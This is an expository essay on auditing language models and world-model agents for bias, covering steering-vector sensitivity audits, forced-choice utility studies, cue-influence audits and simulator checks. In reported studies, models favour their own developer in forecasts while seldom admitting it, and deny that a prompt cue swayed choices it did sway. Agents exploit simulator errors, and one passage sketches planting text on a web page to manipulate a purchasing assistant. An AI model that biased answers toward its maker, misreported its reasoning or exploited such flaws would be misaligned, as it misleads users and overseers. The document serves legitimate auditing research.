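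Zero on a probe's scale is therefore a poor definition of neutrality. It would be safer to compare the probe's readings on matched prompts, such as one about the Heritage Foundation and one about the ACLU, because any constant offset or habit of style that affects both equally would cancel.

### Whether post-training cuts the connection

Tam concludes that post-training cuts the causal link between the model's party representations and its output. Her main evidence is another steering experiment, in which she added single features to both models as they answered 12 prompts. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature at full strength, and a moral imperative with a progressive feature. The Instruct model described the programmes' official aims in both cases.

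This is a real difference, and the pushes were not trivial. The anti-Biden feature moved the party score by 1.46, almost nine times the gap between the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic one. However, no other single feature moved it further, and the full party direction moved it by 12.00 at the same strength. (Adding six units of a direction of length 1 should move the score by 6, so the scale can't be exactly as Tam describes it. The comparison holds if she scored every direction in the same way.)

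The first paper had already shown that steering the Instruct model along the full direction changes what it writes, which would not happen if post-training had severed the pathway. The results better fit the weaker claim that, after post-training, it takes a stronger or differently aimed push to produce partisan text. Tam similarly describes the model's neutrality as real but fragile.

A fairer test would steer each model along directions found in that model, using the same prompt format for both and raising the strength in small steps. Readers would then judge the slant of each text without knowing which model wrote it. If it took more strength to change the Instruct model's stance than the base model's, post-training would have weakened the connection. If no strength changed the Instruct model's stance before its text became incoherent, "severed" would be a reasonable description.

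Both studies also examine only one model, which has eight billion weights. Meta post-trained it without reinforcement learning, and Tam notes that other methods could have different effects. She also suggests that a model could infer a user's politics over a long conversation and drift towards them without anyone altering its activations, but neither paper tests this. Both papers do show that a model's balanced answers don't protect it from manipulation by someone who has its weights.

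### Tests that force a choice

Many earlier studies report that chatbots lean left, which conflicts with Tam's results. She attributes the difference to the format of the tests. Researchers have typically used questionnaires such as the Political Compass, which require a model to agree or disagree with statements like "The government should regulate corporations more", even if it would otherwise present both sides. On her account, the format could produce the left lean, because the answers a model falls back on may happen to be ones that the questionnaire codes as progressive.

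This explains how both results could be true, but the lean could still do harm. A model that shortlists applicants or picks a supplier also has to give a definite answer, and its fallback answer then decides the outcome. Tam's first paper also leaves open whether the model leans left, since some of the model's answers still leaned left after she removed the party component.

Two tests can help separate some of the possible explanations for a model's apparent lean. If a model agrees with both "The government should regulate corporations more" and "The government should regulate corporations less", it is agreeing with whatever it reads. Adding a "no preference" option shows how much of the lean depends on forcing the model to choose.

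Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew much larger conclusions from forced choices. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, repeated this over many pairs, and fitted a utility to each outcome, that is, a number for how much the model favours it. In their method the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μₓ with variance σₓ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

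P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The choices of larger models fitted such a scheme more closely than those of smaller ones. Probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations. Some of the utilities were disturbing, with different values for human lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

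Critics doubt that the answers are stable enough to support this. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that surveys of models' cultural preferences gave different results after small changes in presentation. Forced choice adds another problem, because a model with no real preference still has to pick an option. If it picks the same option 55% of the time out of habit, the formula turns that habit into a difference in utility. The probes don't remove this doubt, because they predict numbers derived from the forced choices. A good fit also doesn't show that a model pursues the options it scores highly. The same ranking would have to appear in tasks that don't ask about preferences to show that.

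### Associations behind polite answers

Indirect tests are meant to get around a model's training in what to say. Bai and colleagues based one such test, the LLM Word Association Test, on the Implicit Association Test. The model labels each word in a list with one of two groups. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers score the test by adding the share of stereotypical labels in each of two categories of words, then subtracting 1. A model that gives 9 out of 10 career words to a man's name and 8 out of 10 family words to a woman's scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Random labelling would score about 0, and fully stereotypical labelling scores 1.

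Models that show little bias when researchers ask about it openly still produce systematic stereotypes on this test. The Instruct model similarly produces balanced text while its party direction remains intact. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* finds that letting a model reason step by step before answering selectively reduces this bias. A result obtained with reasoning may therefore not hold without it, and vice versa.

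In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. They measured effort by the number of tokens in those steps, much as tests on people use reaction time. The models generally used more tokens when the required pairing went against a common association than when it followed one. The paper's later version covers o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model, which come from several developers.

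A model may use more tokens on an unusual pairing only because it has seen fewer examples of it, and still get the answer right, so extra tokens alone don't show that its decisions are unfair. A checker can use these results, like the word-embedding scores of 2017, to choose which associations to investigate.

### Forecasts that favour the developer

Some skews concern the company that built the model. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Value Leakage*, a paper from Owain Evans's research group Truthful AI. They asked models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. The company's name shouldn't change a forecast about the whole industry, so they varied the name and compared the answers. They used three wordings and collected 1,000 answers from each model for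 each combination of company and wording.

The table gives the change in the average forecast, in percentage points, when the user named the model's own developer instead of another company. A negative number means the forecast was more favourable to the developer.

| Model | Plain wording | Formal wording | Casual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.1 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 | −8.1 | −6.5 |
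| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.7 | +1.3 | +0.5 |

Claude models favoured Anthropic, the GPT models showed no consistent bias, and Gemini was slightly harsher when the company was Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but seldom said that the conflict had affected its number.

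A commenter on the forum version of *Value Leakage* reanalysed the data for Opus 4.8 and found that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI varied about fivefold across the three wordings, so a thousand answers to each wording are little help in predicting the result for a fourth. When the commenter counted each wording as one observation, the t statistic (the average gap divided by its standard error) was −2.29, short of the ±4.30 needed for significance. One of the paper's authors agreed that three wordings are hardly better than one. The objection is weaker for Opus 4.7, where the same calculation on the gaps in the table gives −7.3.

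The commenter's other objection is harder to dismiss. Gemini, which has no stake in Anthropic, also gave its lowest forecast when the company was Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 was about as favourable to Google as to Anthropic. The models may be reacting to what they have read about each firm rather than to which company made them. However, a summary of Evans's interview with Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast says that naming Google did not lower Claude's estimate, which is hard to reconcile with the Opus 4.8 result.

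The reply pointed to other tasks that leave less room for this. In one, the user quoted a tweet that criticised language models and tagged a company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with such models. Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 points higher when the tagged company was Anthropic. In another, a user considering a duller job at a different company asked for relevant research. Claude models presented the research as more favourable to moving when the user would be joining Anthropic than when the user would be leaving it.

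Betley and colleagues also gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but they were labelled as coming from several. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. So the GPT models were neutral in the forecasts, but an agent built on them was biased when grading. Auditors who use one model to grade others should hide the names of the models being graded.

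These tests measure outputs, but the commenter wanted evidence that the preference exists inside the model. Someone with the weights could look for it by training a probe on texts about the developer and its rivals, then removing the direction it finds while the model makes its forecast, to see whether the gap closes. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, GPT or Gemini because their weights are not public.

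### Loud features and quiet ones

Even with full access, a checker is more likely to notice some features than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to identify two yes-or-no features of each input. The easy feature could be determined from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a complicated combination of them. The network identified both perfectly on new data, and its final layer computed both from the same activations. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in those activations, and the hard one for about 5%.

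Many methods treat variation as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most, so it showed the easy feature clearly and the hard one barely at all. Comparisons between networks were misleading in a similar way. They made a network trained on both questions look much like one trained only on the easy question, and very unlike one trained only on the hard question.

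A probe with good labels is less vulnerable, since it is trained to detect one named feature, even one that barely affects the activations. In this network, a probe could have found the hard feature in the same activations that the final layer used. But the tools that suggest which features to probe for favour those with large effects on the activations. Sparse autoencoders probably share the problem, because they are trained to reproduce activations, and leaving out a feature with little effect on them adds little error. A high AUC shows only that a feature is easy to read from the activations. Party affiliation may stand out in Llama partly because members of Congress show it so plainly in their tweets.

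Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple or common features first, and these take up more of the representation. Training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Complicated features can also take several forms that aren't easily converted into one another, which spreads their signal over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers.

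A value skew can easily depend on a combination of features. Suppose a purchasing assistant favours firm A when the buyer is a public body and firm B when the buyer is private. If half the buyers are public, each firm wins half the contracts, and a checker who looks for a general lean towards firm A will find nothing. The checker can find the skew only by looking at the type of buyer and the firm together.

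Steering can miss skewed values, because checkers usually steer along features they have already found. A strong push on one feature can also suppress others that normally contribute to the answer, making that feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, across widely varied conditions, and then asking which representations account for it. For the purchasing assistant, that means recording its choices for every kind of buyer before deciding which directions to look for.

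## Testing whether a skew changes decisions

A lending model may encode an applicant's gender clearly without using it to decide on the loan. To find out whether the model uses gender, an auditor has to vary it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. The simplest way is to swap "man" for "woman" in the application. But a first name, job or writing style can also suggest gender, and a model may have learned to avoid bias only when the application states gender outright. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) proposes changing the model's representation of gender instead of the text.

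### The audit in six steps

1. Context: establish where people will use the system, what goes in and what comes out. For example, a bank might use a language model to read applicants' financial profiles and label each applicant a good or bad credit risk.
2. Requirement: choose a concept and decide whether the output should depend on it. The bank's predictions should not change with gender, but they should change with a history of late payments.
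3. Test templates: write prompts that resemble real cases, with any explicit mention of the concept removed or set to "unknown".
4. Steering vector: find the direction that represents the concept in this model.
5. Steered runs: run every test prompt several times, setting the concept to a different strength each time.
6. Compliance: calculate how much the output changed and compare that with a threshold.

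For the fourth step, Cyberey and colleagues use the method they introduced in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). They give the model sentences with varying amounts of gendered language, which need not be about loans, and score each one by the probability the model gives to female words minus the probability it gives to male words. The vector starts from the average activation for neutral sentences, and sentences with stronger scores count for more in it. They repeat this at each layer and keep the vector that best separates the genders and tracks the scores.

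In the fifth step, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

Here v̂ is the concept's direction with length 1, v is the same direction rescaled, and h₀ is the average neutral activation. The number ρ measures how much of the concept the activation already contains. Subtracting ρv̂ removes that amount, and adding λv puts back a chosen amount, where λ ranges from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).

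Suppose h = (2, 1), h₀ = (1, 0.5), v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and v is twice as long as v̂. Then ρ = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and removing the concept gives (1.4, 0.2). Setting λ to 0.5 gives (2, 1) again, while setting it to −0.5 gives (0.8, −0.6). Because the original gender signal is removed first, two applicants whose profiles suggest different genders receive the same signal at each value of λ.

The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the output against λ. Suppose the bank's model gives these averages across all test applicants:

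| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bad credit" | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Because the λ values average zero, the slope is the sum of each λ times its probability, divided by the sum of the squared λ values, which gives 0.085 / 2.5 = 0.034. If the bank had set a threshold of 0.02, the model would fail.

The slope measures the effect of changing λ by 1, which is half its range. The fitted gap between the masculine and feminine ends is 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. An auditor who compares the slope, rather than this full gap, with the gap between men and women in an ordinary test will understate the effect of steering.

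A change in probability may also leave every decision the same. If the bank rejects applicants whose probability of bad credit is above 0.5, an applicant at 0.33 is accepted at any λ. But the same slope raises an applicant at 0.48 to 0.514 at the feminine end, and the bank refuses the loan. Opposite effects on different applicants can also cancel out in the average, as with the purchasing assistant that favoured different firms for public and private buyers. A count of flipped decisions for each kind of applicant would be useful alongside the slope.

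### Credit, and a check using first names

Cyberey and colleagues tried the audit on four simulated tasks:

- Credit: predict whether each of 1,000 applicants from a German dataset is a good or bad risk.
- Criminal trials: decide whether to convict a defendant, or impose the death penalty, when the only evidence is a transcript of something the defendant said. The transcripts are in African American Language or in what the paper calls White Mainstream English.
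- Admissions: decide whether to admit a university applicant.
- Medicine: answer multiple-choice questions from medical board exams.

They used three general models with public weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B) and specialist models for law (Saul-7B), finance (Fin-Llama3) and medicine (Med-Llama3). For comparison, they ran a black-box test that changed gender or race in the prompt.

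The table shows the results for credit, in percentage points. A negative number means the model predicted bad credit more often for men. The two steering columns use vectors from different text collections, one of gendered language and one in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. The steering figures are slopes, so the gap between the two ends of the steering range is about double the figure shown.

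| Model | Gender stated | First names | Steering, gendered language | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

Llama shows almost no gender gap when the prompt states the applicant's gender, but its steering score is about 5 points. The paper's main check on that larger figure is in the first-names column. Cyberey and colleagues took names from US birth records, put them into the same profiles without stating gender, and compared names given only to boys with names given only to girls. Llama's gap rose to 4.26 points. For Fin-Llama3, using names reversed the direction of the black-box result, so that it agreed with the steering result. This is good evidence that prompts stating gender can miss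 a dependence on gender that real applications would trigger, since real applicants have names.

The match is looser than the table suggests. When Cyberey and colleagues also included names given to one sex about nine times in ten, Llama's gap fell to 1.26 points. Such names still indicate gender strongly, so the most one-sided names may carry something else as well, such as age or ethnicity. They also write that the gap grows consistently as the names become more one-sided, but Qwen's fell slightly at the extreme, from 1.03 to 0.91. (The paper gives Qwen's result for stated gender as 1.30 in one place and 1.78 in another.)

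A second check asks whether steering disturbs the information that should matter. For each variable x in the profile, such as credit history, they calculated a first-order Sobol' index,

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

which is the share of the variation in the output y that x accounts for by itself. In Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 before any change and 0.34 under steering. Across the five most important variables in each credit model, steering changed no index by more than 0.01. Stating gender changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07.

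This suggests that steering did not scramble the profiles, which is a reasonable worry when editing activations. However, the check can't confirm that the vector represents gender. If steering added 0.05 to every applicant's probability of bad credit, the variation and every index would stay the same, whatever concept the vector represented.

### Convictions, and two vectors for one concept

The trial results are harder to interpret. Here, a positive number means the model convicted more often when the signal was Black. The first two result columns come from prompts, which signal race either through the transcript's dialect or by naming the defendant's race. The last two come from steering, with one vector made from texts in the two dialects and the other from the identity texts.

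| Model | Dialect in prompt | Race named | Steering, dialect texts | Steering, identity texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is more robust than prompting, because the two vectors always agree on the direction of the bias in this task and usually on its size. That holds for the three general models, but for Saul-7B, which was trained on legal text, one vector gives more than four times the score of the other. An auditor with a threshold of 10 points would fail the model using the first vector and pass it using the second. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the scores differ because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales. An auditor of a new model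 would also have to choose a layer and a scale, without knowing which were right.

In the admissions task, Llama's race scores had opposite signs with the two vectors, −0.15 with one and 0.25 with the other. Both scores are tiny, so this matters little in practice, but it limits the claim of consistency.

Agreement between the vectors is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because the same procedure produced both and they point in similar directions. If both picked up informal writing along with race, they could agree closely and both be wrong. This risk is especially high for the dialect vector, since some of its African American Language texts came from Twitter and people translated them into the other dialect. The identity texts partly reduce the risk because people wrote them for a different purpose.

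When the prompt named race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, the reverse of the steering result. Post-training may have made the models lenient when race is explicit, but left an association between race and guilt that appears in other ways. Or the vectors may represent something other than race. Cyberey and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models often assigned a sentence to a different group from the one in its label.

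An auditor could test these explanations by steering the model on prompts that already name the defendant's race and by repeating the audit with a vector for informal writing. The auditor could also steer with random vectors of the same length. If many of them changed Saul-7B's conviction rate by 5 or 20 points, its race scores would mean little. Cyberey and colleagues report no such test.

Whichever explanation is right, a 14.70-point difference also violates a requirement that convictions not depend on race. The first step of the audit determines which result matters more. A court that gives the model case files stating race needs to know about the leniency, while a court that gives it only transcripts needs to know about the effect of dialect.

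Steering can also miss bias that a plain prompt reveals. On the admissions and medical tasks, most gaps were under 1 point, which Cyberey and colleagues offer as evidence that their method does not exaggerate bias. But when prompts stated applicants' race and gender as well as their names, Qwen's acceptance rates differed by race by 3.18 points. Its steering scores were only 0.88 and 0.14, so even the gaps between the two ends of the steering range were smaller than the gap under prompting.

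### Activations that no real input produces

Steering could change a decision by pushing the model into a state it would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common ways of editing activations, including adding the difference between two averages, all produced activations outside the natural range. They also built a tiny network that shows how this can mislead researchers.

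The network has activations of four numbers and assigns an input to class A if any of three units in the next layer becomes active. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. There are four natural activations:

| Natural activation | Class | Third unit's sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | −1 |
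| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | −2 |

No real input activates the third unit, so it plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit's sum to 0.5. The network now outputs A, as someone testing the vector would expect, but it does so entirely through the third unit.

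In a credit audit, too, a steep slope might reflect a pathway that gender never triggers in real applications. Cyberey and colleagues reduce this risk by scaling λ to the range of gender signals in a set of validation sentences. But those sentences are not loan applications, and the researchers acknowledge that the range may differ in a real audit. They also add the vector at every token, including those for the loan amount and the telephone line, where a strong gender signal may be unnatural.

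Some researchers check whether edited activations look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of the model Gemma 3, compares activations before and after editing by their cosine similarity (how closely they point the same way) and the ratio of their lengths. The length ratios stayed between 0.91 and 1.10, close to the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. These checks are a sensible minimum, but the tiny network would pass both. Its edited activation has a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the original, which is higher than the similarity between any two natural activations (at most 0.71). It is 1.32 times as long as the original, which is within the natural variation of up to 1.41 times. Looking for units that are active only under steering would catch the problem.

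Unnatural activations can be harmless, because later layers may be unaffected by the unusual part, but they can also cause harm that a test doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues extended their network so that the same edit gave the expected answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another. They recommend reporting how much edited activations differ from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts.

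The audit also assumes that intermediate values of λ represent intermediate amounts of the concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations in a straight line from one weekday to another. The probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. When the path instead followed the curve that natural activations lie on, the probability moved smoothly through the days in between.

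Llama may represent gender along a straighter line than the days of the week, but this may not hold for age. In the same study, straight-line distances between activations for different ages correlated at only 0.36 with the differences between the model's outputs, while distances along the curve correlated at 0.999. The task was simple arithmetic about people's ages, so it doesn't settle how Llama represents a borrower's age. But anyone auditing for age discrimination should check the shape of the representation first, because a slope fitted along the wrong path could be close to zero even if age affects the decision.

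### Setting the threshold

Cyberey and colleagues define compliance using a threshold, ε, but do not specify its value. If the output should not depend on a concept, the size of the slope must be no more than ε, and if it should depend on the concept, the slope must be at least ε. The invented bank's model has a slope of 0.034, so it fails if ε is 0.02 and passes if ε is 0.05. A bank that chose ε after seeing the result could always pass, so it should fix ε in advance. It should also fix the texts and the rule for selecting a layer in advance, because each can change the score, as the Saul-7B results show.

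Slopes for random directions would help in setting the limit, because they would show how much the output moves when an auditor disturbs the model in no particular way. A gender slope within that range would be weak evidence of bias. Measurement alone can't determine how much dependence on gender is acceptable, because that depends on how much a wrong decision harms the applicant and on what the law allows. A lender has an interest in a loose limit. A later section discusses who should have the authority to set such limits.

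### Audits by prompt alone

Outsiders usually can't steer a commercial model, but they can learn a good deal by prompting it. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked models with public weights about a Black or white man with a given credit score, keeping everything else the same. At scores below 600, Mistral v0.3 generally offered Black applicants higher interest rates, but at low scores it was also more confident that they should get the loan. An auditor who asked only about interest rates or only about approval would misjudge the model's bias.

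Cook and Kazinnik then added a vector to the models' activations to counteract race, which reduced the gaps by 33% on average and by up to 70%. This suggests that the models' representation of race contributed to their decisions. Cook and Kazinnik doubt that prompt instructions can do the same, and warn that such instructions may only mask the bias.

Besides the facts of a case, a real prompt may state the user's preference or mention what other people chose. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil et al., 2026) tested each choice without any such cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B. The cues included "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group, an invented survey, and three example answers that all favoured one group.

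The effect of a cue can be measured as the change it causes in the log-odds of a choice. Suppose a model saves the young over the old 60% of the time, and a cue favouring the young raises this to 80%. The effect is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98. If the matching cue for the old raises their share only from 40% to 45%, its effect is 0.20. The model is therefore much easier to push towards the young than towards the old, which can't be inferred from the original 60%.

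Blandfort and colleagues ran this audit on DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They tested the models on choices about whom to save from death, ambiguous questions from the social-bias benchmark BBQ, and everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas collection.

| | Saving lives | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change caused by a cue, in points | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
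| Average change on repeating the test without a cue, in points | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Neutral cases that were easier to push one way | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The changes are far too large to be random variation. In one extreme case, a single sentence moved DeepSeek's choice rate on BBQ from 47% to either 2% or 95%. "Neutral" in the table means the model's original choices were not detectably different from an even split, so a standard bias test would have passed those cases. Correcting for the large number of statistical tests reduced the shares that were easier to push one way to 43.0%, 28.6% and 3.4%.

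An uneven response can be desirable. On the BBQ bias benchmark, the models tended to link bad traits with people on low incomes, but cues against that stereotype affected them more than cues for it. People still have to decide whether the imbalance the audit finds is a fault.

Some cues pushed choices the opposite way. When GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, 73% of the significant effects on BBQ and 75% of those on saving lives went against the cue. Reasoning traces from several of the models suggest that the models often interpreted a cue as encouragement to discriminate and overcorrected.

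In a small pilot, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which group of visa applicants to process first. It chose applicants affiliated with a Christian parish over those affiliated with an Islamic centre 89% of the time. The parish group's share fell to 11% when the prompt said that the office had usually put that group first, and rose to 98% when the prompt said the same of the Islamic centre group. In another pilot, about emergency care, GPT-5.2 was nearly neutral between patients arriving by private ambulance and patients arriving on foot from a bus station. But when the prompt said that the head of emergency medicine preferred one group, GPT-5.2 favoured the patients on foot at least 81% of the time, whichever group that was.

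These pilots tested one model, without reasoning, on a few invented scenarios. The main experiments also forced a choice between two options, and for BBQ the researchers removed the option "unknown", which was often the right answer. The audit therefore measures how choices change under pressure in these conditions, and Blandfort and colleagues caution against treating the result as a measure of a model's values.

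The reversals still matter for manipulation, because exploiting them requires no access to a model's internals. If a supplier knew that a purchasing assistant reacted against crude endorsements, it could put a crude endorsement of its rival on a web page that the assistant reads. Blandfort and colleagues warn of this kind of misuse. Anyone reviewing the page later would see text that appeared to favour the firm that lost.

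Asking a model whether a cue changed its decision may not reveal that it did. After some of the choices, the researchers asked whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the decision and whether it had done so. In 78% of the cases with a significant reversal, the model's answer correctly identified the cue but stated that it had made no difference. DeepSeek reversed much less often, and in 92% of its reversals on saving lives, its answer acknowledged that the cue had affected the choice.

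Reasoning did not reliably protect the models either. On the life-saving choices, it reduced the effect of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference, by 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of the three example answers, both on those choices and on BBQ, apparently because the models treated the examples as evidence of what the task required. A bank that includes past decisions in its prompts as examples should therefore test its model with those examples, and again with examples skewed in the opposite direction.

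## Checking a simulator that an AI plans with

A lending audit varies the applicant and checks how the decision changes. Auditing an agent that plans with a learned simulator also requires checking the simulator's predictions, because the agent chooses actions by their predicted consequences. If those predictions are wrong about some situations or people, the agent can treat people badly even if its goal is reasonable and its decision rule ignores group membership.

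### Training in imagination

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the simulator inside DreamerV3, an agent that they trained on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. At each moment:

1. The encoder compresses the latest observation into a short code.
2. A memory combines that code with the agent's latest action and the memory's earlier contents.
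3. From the memory alone, the simulator predicts the next code before the next observation arrives.
4. From the memory and the code, which together make up the latent state, it predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue.

When the real observation arrives, the gap between the predicted code and the encoder's code shows how to correct the simulator.

DreamerV3 trains its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) only on sequences it predicts, which researchers call imagined. Each sequence starts from a recorded state. DreamerV3 picks an action, predicts the next state and reward, and continues for 16 steps, using each predicted state in place of one encoded from a new observation. Another network estimates the rewards that would follow the last step. Training then makes actions more probable if they led to high predicted total reward.

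DreamerV3 also keeps acting in the real environment and adds the results to its records. If the simulator overrates an action, the agent tries it and records an outcome worse than predicted. An error that underrates an action can last longer. Suppose a purchasing agent's simulator wrongly predicts that a small supplier will deliver late. The agent seldom orders from that supplier, so it collects little evidence against the prediction.

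*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings alone, with no feedback from the game during training. A fixed set of recordings can therefore be enough for a long and difficult task.

### Missing situations and profitable errors

A recording can also lack the events that matter most. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator's public recording covers 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. Singh trained policies inside simulators and then ran them in a separate physics model. With policies from every simulator that Singh trained from scratch, the robot fell or stood still. This may be partly because the recording contains no falls, and partly because the simulator's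 fall predictor trained only on real states, never on the slightly wrong states that the simulator generates.

The same thing could happen with people. If a delivery robot's simulator was trained on data from pavements with hardly any wheelchair users, a policy trained inside it would learn little about leaving room for them.

Training also favours any error that raises the predicted reward. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the example of a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. Suppose a trip earns 8 points at low speed and 10 at high speed, a skid loses 100 points, and only fast driving causes skids. If the real risk is 5%, fast driving is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average, so driving slowly is better. If the simulator puts the risk at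 1%, fast driving seems to be worth 9 points, and the car learns to drive fast.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversal in which one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment. It proves that, in large sets of policies, some pair is always reversed unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or all the policies score the same in either the simulator or the real environment. The proof doesn't show that training will end up at a reversed pair, or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also shows that an agent can avoid a looser form of exploitation by planning over a short enough horizon.

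In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a simulator of a game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Raising a setting called temperature made the simulator more random, which made such tricks less dependable.

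| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. Anyone who chose a policy by its simulated score would have picked the one in the table that did worst in the real game. Only tests in the real game showed which temperature worked best.

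The problem also occurs in simulators newer than those of 2018. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box jumped into the hand. The researchers ran that policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the simulator.

Exploitation isn't always visible, though. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated balancing task. The paper suggests this is probably because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so real observations correct its predictions before an error can grow.

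### How errors compound

If a simulator is right 98% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is still right after n steps is 0.98ⁿ. That is 72% after 16 steps, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100.

Compounding errors also widen gaps between groups. Suppose 99% of a delivery robot's steps involve people on foot, for whom the simulator is right 98.2% of the time, and 1% involve wheelchair users, for whom it is right 80% of the time. The simulator's overall accuracy is still 98%. But it gets ten steps in a row right 83% of the time for people on foot and 11% of the time for wheelchair users.

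Real errors are seldom independent. One mistake can put the simulator in an unfamiliar state where more mistakes follow, or the simulator can damp small errors. Singh found that the length of the sequences used in training determined which happened. Simulators trained to predict a single step scored better one step ahead, but after two seconds (100 steps) their error was 2.6 times that of simulators trained on their own longer predictions. Deleting 30% of a simulator's weights preserved 90% of its skill at one step but only 39% at two seconds. A checker should therefore measure error over the number of steps the agent plans ahead.

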